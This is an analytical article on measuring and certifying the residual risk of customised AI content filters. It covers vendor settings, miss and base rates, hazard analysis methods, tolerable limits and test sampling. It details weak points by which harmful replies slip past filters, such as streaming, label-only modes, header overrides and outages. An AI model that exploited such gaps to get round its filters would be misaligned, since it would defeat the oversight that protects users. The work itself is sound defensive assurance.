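# Testing and Certifying the Residual Risk of Customised AI Content Filters

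## Configurable content filters and the harm they let through

A content filter is a component, separate from an AI system's main model, that checks users' prompts or the model's replies and allows or blocks them according to a policy. Many companies call it a guardrail. The main model usually has safety training and refuses many harmful requests itself, and the filter is meant to catch what gets past that training. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all offer filters alongside language models and leave part of the set-up to the customer. Some customers need that freedom. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the filters on its Gemini models, gives the example of a developer of video-game dialogue, who may accept more content rated as dangerous than other businesses would.

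The same filter product lets through a different amount of harm in each deployment, so a figure measured for one customer may not hold for another. Products are also easier to find than evidence about them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems while they run, found that commercial technology for fifteen of them was already in production, but that assurance varied substantially.

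### Where filters sit and how they judge

A filter can check the prompt, the reply, or both. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes both checks in Model Armor, a filter that Google sells for use with models on its own cloud or elsewhere. The application sends the user's prompt to the filter, and if the prompt is acceptable, it goes on to the language model, which drafts a reply. The filter then checks the draft before the user sees it. For agents, which are AI systems that operate other software on a user's behalf, Microsoft offers two more checks in preview, one on what the agent proposes to send to a tool and one on what the tool returns.

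A prompt filter checks only the request, which is an imperfect guide to the reply. An innocent question can draw a dangerous answer, and an alarming message can draw a kind reply with a crisis line number. A reply filter checks the actual text but may act too late, because many applications stream the reply, showing it piece by piece as the model produces it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the service sends each segment to the user once it is complete and stops when it detects content that it must block, by which time the earlier segments are on the screen. A filter also may not check the whole conversation. Model Armor inspects each prompt and reply without the earlier turns, and Microsoft checks the latest user message for its main harm categories.

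Three kinds of filter are in use. One kind, the scored classifier, is a model trained to sort text into fixed categories and give each a number or level. In a sample response from Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked draft scores 0.95 for the probability of being dangerous content and 0.43 for severity, which the service reports as "high" and "medium". The customer's threshold sets the point on that scale at which the filter blocks text.

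Safety-tuned language models do the same job by generating text. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, takes a conversation and a list of harm categories as input and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the harm category. An operator can also use the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as a score. Customers can edit the list of categories because it is part of the input, but the model was tuned on the original list, so its accuracy on a rewritten category needs testing.

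The remaining option is to give a general language model a written policy and ask it to judge content against that policy. Editing the policy is a quick way to change the filter, but a small change of wording can alter the verdicts in unintended ways. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released with open weights in October 2025, falls between this approach and the safety-tuned models because OpenAI tuned it for classification but the developer supplies the policy. A tester could in principle list every setting of a scored classifier with a few levels per category, but customers could write an unlimited number of policies.

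### What customers can change

Microsoft's filter grades four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and offers optional detectors for personal information, copyrighted text and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a system's safety rules, among other things. Google's adjustable categories for Gemini are harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. For Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting language models, AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists insults, hate, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* also describes lists of forbidden terms that customers can attach to prompts or replies, and its *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* advertises custom categories that customers train from examples.

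OpenAI leaves more of the work to the developer. Its 2025 documentation describes a free moderation endpoint that takes text or an image and returns a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of its categories. The developer's own code must do the blocking. Bedrock customers can also get verdicts without blocking, which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls detect mode, or set the filter's strength to "none", which AWS's *enum ContentFilterStrength* defines as no filtering.

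| Service | What the levels grade | What the setting "high" blocks | How a customer stops the blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Severity of the harm | Only high-severity content | With Microsoft's approval |
| Google Gemini API | Probability that the content is unsafe | Only high-probability content | Leaves the filters off, their default state |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | Confidence that the content breaks the policy | Only near-certain violations | Chooses "inspect only" |
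| AWS Bedrock | Confidence that the content is harmful | Everything from low confidence upwards | Chooses detect mode or strength "none" |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | A score from 0 to 1 in each category | No such setting | The endpoint never blocks by itself |

"High" means the most lenient active setting at Microsoft and Google but the strictest at Amazon, where it refers to the strength of the filter. Microsoft's own pages add to the confusion. In June 2026 they correctly said that the Low threshold flags everything of low severity and above, while High flags only the most severe content, but they reversed the labels, calling Low "Least restrictive" and High "Most restrictive". Microsoft also advised customers to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds, but customers who follow that advice literally will start with the weakest filter. A record of a customer's configuration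 should therefore state what the filter blocks as well as the name of the setting.

A more basic difference is what the levels measure. A severity threshold sets the level of assessed harm at which the filter starts to block, and of the services in the table, only Microsoft's grades severity directly. Google warns that the Gemini API blocks content based on its probability of being unsafe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may have a higher probability of being unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" may be more severe. This kind of filter can let through a rare but grave item because the classifier assigned it a low probability. On Google Cloud, a threshold set in code blocks by default when either probability or severity is high enough, but Google Cloud notes that the web console uses probability alone.

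Default settings differ between providers, so "on default settings" does not describe a common level of protection. Microsoft filters all four harm categories at medium severity in both prompts and replies. Google turns its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing the models' own safety, and keeps only fixed protections such as those for child safety. One Google Cloud code sample still lists blocking at medium and above as the default, which is outdated and could mislead an assessor who relies on documentation. *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, documentation from Turbot, a company that sells tools for checking cloud settings, lists the defaults in Amazon's console as medium strength for five categories and high strength for prompt attacks.

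Label-only modes are useful for testing because the customer can log what a filter would have blocked without disturbing users. But unless the application acts on the labels, a filter in this mode lets every harmful draft through, even if its labels are accurate. Much the same is true of Model Armor's "inspect and block" mode, in which the filter returns a verdict and the calling service has to enforce it. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal either problem.

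Every Microsoft customer can move the thresholds. Turning filters partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval, and in June 2026 Microsoft considered only customers and partners under one of its account teams or in an eligible programme. In May 2026 a customer reported in the Microsoft forum thread *azure openai api content filtering problems* that Microsoft had rejected its application, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and had said it could not then accept applications to become a managed customer. Any Google Cloud customer can turn the Gemini filters off, but then gets no scores. Only some customers can use the setting that removes blocking and still returns scores, so the others can turn the filter off more easily than they can measure what it would have caught.

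A configuration consists of the categories in use, their thresholds, whether each category blocks content or only labels it, and any rules the customer has written. A Microsoft template for a single configuration has fourteen entries, seven for prompts and seven for replies. Every customer can choose among three thresholds for each of the four harm categories, for prompts and replies separately, which alone allows 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. The configuration on file may not be the one in force, because an agent's settings fully override those of the underlying model, and a developer can specify a different configuration in the header of a single request.

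### From a miss rate to a residual risk

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the filter allows. The over-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Each rate is calculated only among harmful or only among harmless items, so neither shows how many harmful items there are.

That comes from the base rate, the share of exchanges in a deployment whose draft is harmful under the stated policy. Multiplying the two gives the residual rate, the number of harmful replies delivered per exchange:

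residual rate = base rate × miss rate

A hypothetical health-information service answers questions about symptoms, medicines and diet. It handles 1,000,000 exchanges a month, and 1 in 1,000 of its draft replies is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful drafts. With a filter that misses 5% of them, the service delivers 50 harmful replies a month, or 1 in every 20,000 exchanges. If the operator relaxes the settings and the miss rate rises to 20%, it delivers 200. A second customer uses the same filter at the 5% setting, but its users ask about riskier things and 1 in 100 of its drafts is harmful. At the same volume, it delivers 500 harmful replies a month. That is two and a half times as many as the first service delivers with the relaxed settings, even though the miss rate, the figure a vendor would publish, is only a quarter as high.

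Overall accuracy is still less informative. On the health service's traffic, a filter that allowed everything would be right about 99.9% of the drafts.

Operators relax their filters because strict ones block too many harmless drafts. At an over-block rate of 1%, a filter would withhold 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless drafts each month, while stopping 950 harmful ones at the 5% miss rate. More than nine in ten of the blocked drafts would be mistakes. Users would complain about those, but many of the 50 harmful drafts that got through would go unreported. Google Cloud also suggests starting Model Armor's hate speech and harassment filters at the "high" confidence setting, which is the most lenient, and advises against the strictest setting for general content because it blocks harmless material. Testing is needed to find out how much such changes affect the miss rate.

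The base rate in this example already includes the effect of any prompt filter. A blocked prompt never leads to a draft, so changing the prompt settings changes the base rate for the reply filter. The miss rates of the two filters can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. If the prompt filter misses 20% of the requests that would lead to harm and the reply filter misses 5% of harmful drafts in general, independence would give a combined miss rate of 1%. But filters from the same provider may well miss the same slang or the same rare topic. In the worst case, every harmful draft that the reply filter would miss comes from a prompt that the prompt filter also missed. The combined miss rate is then 5%, and the prompt filter prevents none of the harm that the reply filter would have let through.

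What counts as a miss also depends on whose policy defines harm. Microsoft classes instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss as low-severity self-harm content, so the default threshold of medium allows them by design. A health service would surely count them as harmful. If 30 of its 1,000 harmful drafts a month contain such instructions, the filter lets all 30 through even if the classifier grades them correctly, and they account for three of the five percentage points in the miss rate. Improving the classifier would not help, so the operator has to change the threshold or add a rule.

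The miss rate can also change when the settings stay the same. Microsoft trained and tested its four main classifiers on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so a service's miss rate may change if its users begin to write in Polish. Outages also let harmful content through. When Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the response includes an error message that developers can check for. If that happened in 1% of the health service's exchanges, regardless of content, 10 harmful drafts a month would meet no filter and a working filter would miss 5% of the other 990. The service would then deliver about 60 harmful replies a month instead of 50, and a laboratory test of the classifier would not reveal the difference.

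Finally, the harm done by fifty harmful replies depends on their severity, since they could be poor diet tips or lethal doses. Residual risk is the harm expected to remain with the filter in place. For each class of harm, it is the number of exchanges × the residual rate (base rate × miss rate) × a severity weight, and the total is the sum across classes. Say that 900 of the service's harmful drafts are minor, with a weight of 1, and 100 are severe, with a weight of 20. A filter that misses 5% of each class delivers 45 minor and 5 severe replies, for a weighted total of 45 + 100 = 145. Another filter misses 4% of the minor drafts and 14% of the severe ones, so it delivers 36 minor and 14 severe replies. Its overall miss rate is also 5%, but its weighted total is 36 + 280 = 316. The weights are a judgement, and people will dispute them. Leaving them out gives every harm a weight of 1, which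 is also a judgement and is hard to defend for a health service.

### Two meanings of "certify"

Certifying a filter can mean two things. One is issuing a statistical certificate, which states with a given confidence, and under given assumptions, that a rate is below a given level. For the health service, it might state with 95% confidence that the filter in this configuration misses fewer than 5% of harmful drafts, for drafts sampled at random from March's traffic and judged under the policy in force that month. Anyone with the data can check the arithmetic without relying on the issuer's reputation. The certificate applies to April only if that month's traffic resembles March's.

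It also describes only the miss rate, so bounding the harm delivered takes a second measurement, of the base rate. Suppose the tester can establish, again with 95% confidence, only that the base rate is below 2 in 1,000. The bound on harmful replies is then 0.05 × 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 100 a month, twice the figure in the example. Because either bound might be wrong, the guaranteed confidence in the combined claim falls to 90%.

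The other meaning is an attestation, in which a responsible or independent body declares that a product, organisation or process meets certain criteria, and answers for that declaration. An attestation may rest on a statistical certificate, but many include no rate. For instance, Google Cloud reports that the infrastructure behind Model Armor undergoes regular independent audits to maintain certifications that include ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. Such an audit can be sound without giving the operator of the health service a figure to replace the 5%.

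## Hazard analysis of a customised filter

A test of a content filter measures only the failures that someone thought to put in the sample. Suppose the operator of the health service hires a contractor to test its filter, and the contractor collects a few hundred harmful texts in each of the four categories that Microsoft grades (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). A wrong paracetamol dose for a small child fits none of these categories, so the sample contains no wrong doses. The contractor's miss rate may be accurate and still leave out perhaps the most dangerous error a model can make on a service about medicines. Microsoft offers a separate detector for replies that depart from their source documents, but in late 2025 it was still in preview and off by default.

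Hazard analysis is a methodical search for the ways a system could cause harm, used to decide what to test and what to redesign. It is routine in aviation and the car industry but much rarer in AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) also criticises selective testing and undocumented assumptions.

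There appears to be no published hazard analysis of a content filter. The closest work is probably *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, in which Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) analysed their own language-model tool for writing safety analyses. The tool checks the model's output automatically and blocks the finished report from going out while errors remain. An engineer can override the block by giving a reason. The hazards they identified include a rule set that changes between runs and a report that someone emails with its errors unresolved. A content filter has close counterparts to both, but an analyst studying one has to start from the general method and the provider's documentation.

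### Losses, hazards and controllers

Mylius used STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), as did Tetteh and colleagues. The method was developed at MIT, and its standard text is Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018). *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes STPA's central premise, that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. The analyst defines losses and hazards, draws a model of who controls what, lists the ways each control action could be unsafe, and works out what could cause those unsafe actions.

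A loss is harm, damage or cost that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the health service, losses include injury to a user who followed a reply and injury to a user who needed urgent information and did not get it. The operator might add damage to its reputation or a breach of the law.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The service is in such a state when it shows a user a harmful reply, when it withholds a reply that a user urgently needs, or when nobody at the operator knows which configuration is in force. The operator cannot choose its users, so the analyst assumes the user least likely to notice a mistake. If a reply gives a lethal dose, a pharmacist will probably spot the error, but a frightened parent may not.

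Each hazard implies a constraint, for example that the service must not show harmful replies. These constraints can conflict. A filter that blocked everything would never show a harmful reply, but it would violate the constraint against withholding urgent help. Over-blocking therefore belongs in the hazard analysis as well as in customer-satisfaction surveys.

The next step is to describe the control structure. A controller is a person, team or piece of software that acts on another part of the system and receives feedback. The application that connects the filter to the user needs its own row because it controls what appears on the screen.

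| Controller | What it does | What feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Sets the limits on customers' choices, approves exceptions, retrains the classifiers | Customers' reports of wrong verdicts |
| Customer's administrator | Writes configurations and attaches them to deployments | Logs, users' complaints |
| Application | Passes on prompts, shows or withholds replies | Verdicts, labels, error messages |
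| Filter | Blocks, labels or allows text | The text it receives |
| Model | Drafts replies | The prompt and the conversation so far |
| User | Asks questions and may act on the replies | The text on the screen |

The provider's row covers development as well as daily operation, because retraining a classifier can change every customer's miss rate. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapted STPA to AI, found that the method could detect sources of harm in both phases.

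Drawing the structure already reveals a weakness in the administrator's feedback, which shows what the filter blocks but not what it misses. According to Microsoft, the application receives an error if the filter rejects the prompt, or a reply marked "content_filter" if it cuts off the draft. It receives neither after a miss, because the filter has judged the draft acceptable. If somebody relaxes the settings, the number of blocks falls, and the logs look much like those from a month in which users asked safer questions.

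Control over the filter is also less concentrated than it appears from the table. An administrator needs the role of Foundry Account Owner or higher to configure Microsoft's filters. But a developer can override the configuration in a request header, and Microsoft's example of such a request uses an ordinary API key. If the override requires no further permission, anyone who writes code for the service can choose any configuration the administrator has created.

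### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. STPA distinguishes four types: the controller does not act, acts when it should not or in the wrong way, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or too late. Applying these types to two of the actions on the health service gives eight candidate unsafe control actions.

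| Type | Filter blocks a draft | Administrator attaches a configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Does not act | Labels a dangerous dose, and the application shows it | Leaves a new deployment on the provider's defaults |
| Acts wrongly | Blocks advice on what to do after an overdose | Attaches a relaxed configuration to the public service |
| Wrong time or order | Blocks a reply that is already on the screen | Attaches the strict configuration after launch |
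| Wrong duration | Stops checking partway through a long reply | Leaves a trial configuration in force after the trial |

At this stage the analyst does not ask how likely an entry is or whether something already prevents it. The documentation answers part of that question.

An administrator could realistically apply a relaxed configuration to the public service by mistake. Suppose the operator opens a second service for pharmacists, who need frank answers about overdoses, and the administrator raises its severity threshold for self-harm to high. On Microsoft's platform one configuration can serve several deployments, so the relaxed one is not restricted to the pharmacists' service. The portal requires confirmation before it replaces a deployment's existing filter. This will catch some slips, but an administrator who mistakenly believes that he has selected the pharmacists' service will confirm.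 Editing a shared configuration could also relax the wrong service. The administrator must detach a configuration from its deployments before deleting it, but Microsoft describes no such step before an edit, which presumably takes effect wherever the configuration is in use. If so, someone could relax the public service's filter without opening that service's settings.

The header is safer in one respect, because a configuration name that does not exist produces an error, so a typing mistake cannot silently disable the filter. However, naming an existing but unsuitable configuration produces no error. The header also has no effect in chats with images, where the default filter applies. If the operator relies on headers to impose strict settings, a user who sends a photograph of a pill packet will get the default settings instead.

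Label-only mode is less likely to cause mistakes in the four main harm categories, where it needs Microsoft's approval, but any customer can choose it for optional detectors such as the one for jailbreaks. For these detectors, Microsoft returns one field showing whether it detected the risk and another showing whether it filtered the text, so a jailbreak attempt in label-only mode comes back as detected but not filtered. If a programmer checks only the "filtered" field, the application will ignore every such warning, even though each component is working as its maker intended.

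Streaming is a similar case. Besides the default mode, Microsoft offers an asynchronous mode that sends the text immediately and the labels afterwards. Developers may choose it for reasons unrelated to safety. The troubleshooting documentation for the AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, lists switching to the asynchronous filter as a solution that users have reported for slow, jerky streaming on Azure.

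An analyst can then take the last step of STPA, which is to write a loss scenario that traces the causes of an unsafe action. In one such scenario, users complain that the health service is slow. A developer assigned to speed it up finds the advice on streaming mode and applies it. The administrator checks the thresholds and finds them unchanged. A user then reads a dangerous dose before the filter's verdict arrives. The causes include conflicting goals and a gap in feedback as well as a technical setting. To address them, the application could hold text back until it has passed the check, or changes of streaming mode could require the administrator's approval. A test would have to record what appeared on the screen, because the filter's final verdict may be correct even when the user has already seen the dangerous text.

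Customers' complaints can suggest further entries, although each of the two below comes from a single customer. Eley (2024), in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, reported on Microsoft's forum that replies were complete in the default mode but broke off early with the asynchronous filter on, while still carrying the normal signal for a finished reply. The problem seemed to arise only when the model drew on the customer's own data. On the health service, such a reply could lose the closing sentence about who must not take a medicine, and the application would receive no sign that it was missing. Klymok (2025) reported that a saved filter never triggered, whichever category he tried. Whatever the cause, an operator can easily guard against this by sending the live service, after every change, a few prompts that the filter should block.

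STPA is laborious. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Mylius replies that an analyst can start with the gravest losses, and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. However, that judgement was made in hindsight, and the pilot concerned the reliability of a service. The results also depend on the analyst. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists subjectivity as a limitation of STPA and of safety analysis in general. Language models can list unsafe control actions and loss scenarios faster, but in two earlier evaluations that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite, at most about half of the model-written results were correct.

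### Failure modes, fault trees and shared failures

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, the analyst asks how it could fail, what the effect would be and how anyone would notice. For the health service, this identifies a filter that times out, a list of forbidden terms that does not load after an update, a log that fills up and stops recording, and a classifier that grades a lethal dose as safe. An analyst using an STPA diagram with a single box for "filter" could easily overlook the term list. FMEA reveals little about the asynchronous mode or the ignored labels, however, because no part has failed.

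Many FMEA worksheets rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to rank the failures. These scores are ordinal. They put failures in order but do not measure how far apart they are, so a severity of 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2. The ranking can therefore depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose a classifier's failure to recognise a lethal dose scores 5 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for detection, which makes 30. Its failure to recognise a harmful diet tip scores 3, 4 and 3, which makes 36, so the diet tip ranks first. If the five severity levels are numbered 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 instead, their order is the same, but the lethal dose scores 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 and ranks above the diet tip, which stays at 36. The severity weights used earlier for residual risk are also open to dispute, but they are at least explicit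 ratios that people can argue about.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from effect to cause. The analyst starts with one unwanted event, such as "a user sees a harmful reply", and works out which combinations of events would cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone. In the health service, a user sees a harmful reply if the model drafts one and the draft gets through. The draft gets through if every filter misses it, or if the filters are not in force because of an outage or the wrong configuration. If each cause has been given a probability, the analyst can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

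Suppose the operator puts two reply filters in a row, and each misses 10% of harmful drafts. If their misses are independent, the share that passes both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

If the second filter misses half of the drafts that the first one missed, the share is

0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5%.

Out of 1,000 harmful drafts, each filter misses 100 in both cases, but both miss the same 10 drafts in the independent case and the same 50 in the other. The operator therefore cannot tell from the two published miss rates which case applies. Someone has to run both filters on the same harmful drafts, including those the first would have blocked, and count the misses they share.

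In engineering, a common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Two filters may be weak in the same languages because they learned from similar data, or they may apply the same written policy, which omits doses for children. An outage can also disable both. Suppose this happens in 1% of exchanges, regardless of content. With a single filter that misses 10% of harmful drafts, the outage raises the share that get through from 10% to 10.9%. With two independent filters of this kind, it raises the share from 1% to about 2%, so outages account for about half the failures. A third filter hosted on the same service would do little to prevent those failures.

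Wisakanto and colleagues warn that fault trees are poorly suited to modern AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network in that way, and retraining may change its behaviour. This objection applies fully to the classifier but less to the outages, configurations and application code around it, which involve ordinary software. A sensible fault tree would treat a miss by the classifier as a single event, with a measured rate that is valid only for one version and one kind of traffic. That rate does not hold for a user who searches for weak spots, because the user chooses which drafts the filter sees.

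It is hard to tell from published comparisons which method is best. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA finds more causes than older methods with less effort, but they are its leading proponents. Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that might leak its developer's code and found causes that an existing analysis had missed, though that analysis was a sketch and not meant to be exhaustive. He also grants that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. For a filter, the three methods seem to complement one another. STPA is the most likely to find harm from parts that work as designed, and FMEA is the most likely to find a neglected part. Only the fault tree shows the effect of a shared failure, but an analyst must first have thought to include the relevant branch.

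### Layers that must all hold

The same caution applies to multiplying the success rates of layers. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single guardrail can certify an AI agent that directs a robot in a care home, because the necessary information arrives at different times. The plan can be checked against the instructions and rules before the robot looks around. Checking that the surroundings are suitable requires sensor data, and checking that the movements are safe is possible only as the robot moves.

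Each of their three layers has an assume-guarantee contract: if its input meets a stated assumption, then with a stated probability its output has a stated property. That property is in turn what the next layer assumes. By the chain rule of probability,

P(safe) = P(plan sound) × P(surroundings suitable, given a sound plan) × P(movement safe, given both).

The formula is exact and does not require independence. In the worked example, the layers have individual success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If they were independent, the robot would be safe with probability 0.787. If nothing is known about how the failures overlap, the probability is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. The chain rule gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, which is higher because the later layers supposedly do better on plans that have passed the first.

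None of these inputs was measured on such a robot, and Bensalem and colleagues, who ran no experiments, call them illustrative. They used published results on two other guardrails as a guide for the 0.95. One of those guardrails recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules in tests on web tasks. They chose 0.90 because language models without a dedicated monitor had missed 12.24% of out-of-domain queries, and they assumed a purpose-built check would do somewhat better. The conditional rates of 0.94 and 0.96, which produce the whole gain over independence, are simply plausible values.

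The figures are also inconsistent. A second formula in the paper, also described as exact, gives 0.826 for the same robot. It assumes that any two layers fail together in 2% of runs, whereas the conditional rate of 0.94 implies 4.3% for the first two. The paper also presents 0.830 as a lower bound, although it exceeds 0.826. It is actually an upper bound, because its calculation omits the runs in which all three layers fail. The chain rule is still valid despite these errors, but 0.857 is not sound evidence of what layering achieves.

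One conclusion of the argument reverses for content filters. The robot is unsafe if any layer fails, so for given failure rates, more runs are safe when the failures coincide. Bensalem and colleagues rightly say that assuming independence is pessimistic for the robot. Two filters in a row let harm through only when both miss it, so for them the same assumption is optimistic, and in the example above it gave 1% instead of 5%. Bensalem and colleagues' advice on shared failures also applies to filters. Layers that run on the same language model may fail together, and using different models helps only in part, because those models have learned from much of the same data.

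### From hazards to a tolerable rate

The operator has to decide how often it will tolerate each kind of harm, because a list of hazards does not define a passing test result. It should decide this before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever rate the filter achieves. Wisakanto and colleagues cite a precedent from aviation, where the probability of a catastrophic failure must stay below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

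The calculation runs backwards through the formula for the residual rate:

highest acceptable miss rate = tolerable residual rate ÷ base rate

The health service has 1,000,000 exchanges a month, of which 100 lead to severely harmful drafts, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. If the operator tolerates one severe reply a month, the tolerable residual rate is 1 in 1,000,000, so the filter may miss at most 1% of severe drafts. The operator also needs to limit how often the filter withholds help. Suppose 500 harmless drafts a month answer urgent questions.

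| Hazard | Drafts at risk each month | Tolerated each month | Limit for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sees severe harm, such as a dangerous dose | 100 | 1 | Miss rate of 1% |
| User sees minor harm, such as poor diet advice | 900 | 90 | Miss rate of 10% |
| User does not get urgent help | 500 | 1 | Over-block rate of 0.2% |

The earlier filter that missed 5% of each class let through 45 minor replies, which is well within the limit, but it also let through 5 severe ones, which is five times the number allowed. An over-block rate of 1% would also be five times the limit for urgent answers if it applied equally to them.

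The tolerated numbers are value judgements, and clinicians and patients have a better claim to make them than the engineers who know what the filter can do. Copying aviation's figure would not settle the matter. One severe reply in a billion exchanges would mean one in about 83 years on this service, and the filter could miss only 1 severe draft in 100,000. The service would take about 83 years to produce that many severe drafts, so no test on its own traffic could show that the filter meets this limit. The comparison is also loose, because a dangerous reply injures someone only if a reader acts on it, whereas a catastrophic failure in flight is itself the accident. How many readers would act on such a reply is unknown, so the cautious course is to count every one as a loss.

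The base rate may be uncertain too, particularly before launch. Where data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, each perhaps a factor of ten wide, and recording the reasons. If the operator knows only that there will be between 100 and 1,000 severe drafts a month, the acceptable miss rate is between 1% and 0.1%, and the operator should plan for 0.1% until it has counted the actual number of severe drafts.

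Each limit has to cover every path to the hazard, including filter outages. Suppose again that an outage leaves 1% of exchanges unfiltered. On average, one of the 100 severe drafts each month then reaches a user unchecked. That is the whole allowance, so even a perfect classifier would only just meet the limit. The application could withhold replies whenever the filter is down, but it would then also withhold about 5 of the 500 urgent answers, and the operator tolerates only one. It could instead send a fixed message with the emergency number, which needs no filter because the model does not write it. This might satisfy both limits if clinicians accept the message as an adequate answer to an urgent question.

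## Drawing and labelling the test sample

A limit such as a 1% miss rate for severe drafts is useful only if someone can measure the filter against it. The tester needs a set of drafts, the filter's decision on each, and a reliable judgement of which ones are harmful. The drafts can come from a public benchmark, from people or models who write them for the test, or from the customer's own traffic, and their source determines which claims the result can support.

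### Benchmarks, synthetic items and real traffic

Public benchmarks are cheap and let a tester compare several filters on the same items, but those items may look nothing like the messages a particular service receives. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured similarity by shared words, giving rarer words more weight, and by a neural network's numerical representations of meaning. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries by shared words, and 0.19 and 0.055 by meaning.

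Some of this gap would arise anyway, because ordinary queries cover so many subjects. But the benchmarks also differed from the real queries on two measures of the distance between whole collections. On those measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both does not make a test sample much more like deployment traffic.

Kaur limits the finding to ordinary traffic, which is only part of what a service receives. A benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from everyday conversation and still resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

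A clean result, in which the filter misses nothing, puts an upper bound on the miss rate only for the kind of drafts the tester drew. The contractor whose sample contained no wrong doses, for instance, could not say how many the filter would miss. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution puts no upper bound on harm in another unless some assumption links the two.

One possible assumption is that the filter misses the same share of each type of harm in both places. Say that 90% of a benchmark's harmful items encourage self-harm, of which the filter misses 1%, and 10% are wrong doses, of which it misses 20%. Its miss rate on the benchmark is 2.9%. If wrong doses make up 60% of the health service's harmful drafts and self-harm the other 40%, the assumption implies a miss rate of

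0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%.

The assumption fails if the wrong doses on the service are subtler than those in the benchmark, and the tester can check this only by reading drafts from the service.

Synthetic items can cover hazards that no benchmark includes. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, describe using language models to write training examples for a filter. For a new category of harm, they match harmful examples, such as help with gambling, with harmless ones on the same topic, such as advice against it, so that the filter cannot succeed just by recognising the topic. A tester could use similarly matched examples to measure over-blocking.

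But whoever writes a synthetic set also chooses what proportion of it is harmful. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a guardrail on a small hand-written set and reports a precision (the share of blocks that were correct) of 0.733 and a recall (one minus the miss rate) of 0.688. It warns against reading these figures as rates for real traffic. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Most of the health service's blocks were mistakes because so few of its drafts were harmful.

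Only a random sample of the customer's own traffic can be used to estimate rates for that deployment directly. However, there is no traffic before launch, and a quiet month may contain no attacks. Failures are easier to generalise than clean results, because a miss on any item proves that the filter can miss an item of that kind. It therefore makes sense to search for weaknesses with benchmarks and synthetic items, and to estimate rates from traffic. According to Ming and colleagues, missing categories of harm are discovered mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed the filter letting through requests for help with gambling.

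### Sampling what the filter allowed

The tester has to read drafts that the filter allowed, because a log of blocked drafts contains no misses. User complaints are a poor substitute for reading them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its policies. That share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. The tester also needs a sample of the blocked drafts, because the miss rate is a share of all harmful drafts, including those the filter caught.

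A simple random sample of allowed drafts wastes most of the labelling. If 50 of 1,000,000 allowed drafts are harmful, a sample of 3,000 will contain 0.15 harmful drafts on average, and about six in seven such samples will contain none. The tester can use the filter's score to divide the allowed drafts into strata, which are groups sampled separately, and label a larger share of the drafts that the filter came close to blocking.

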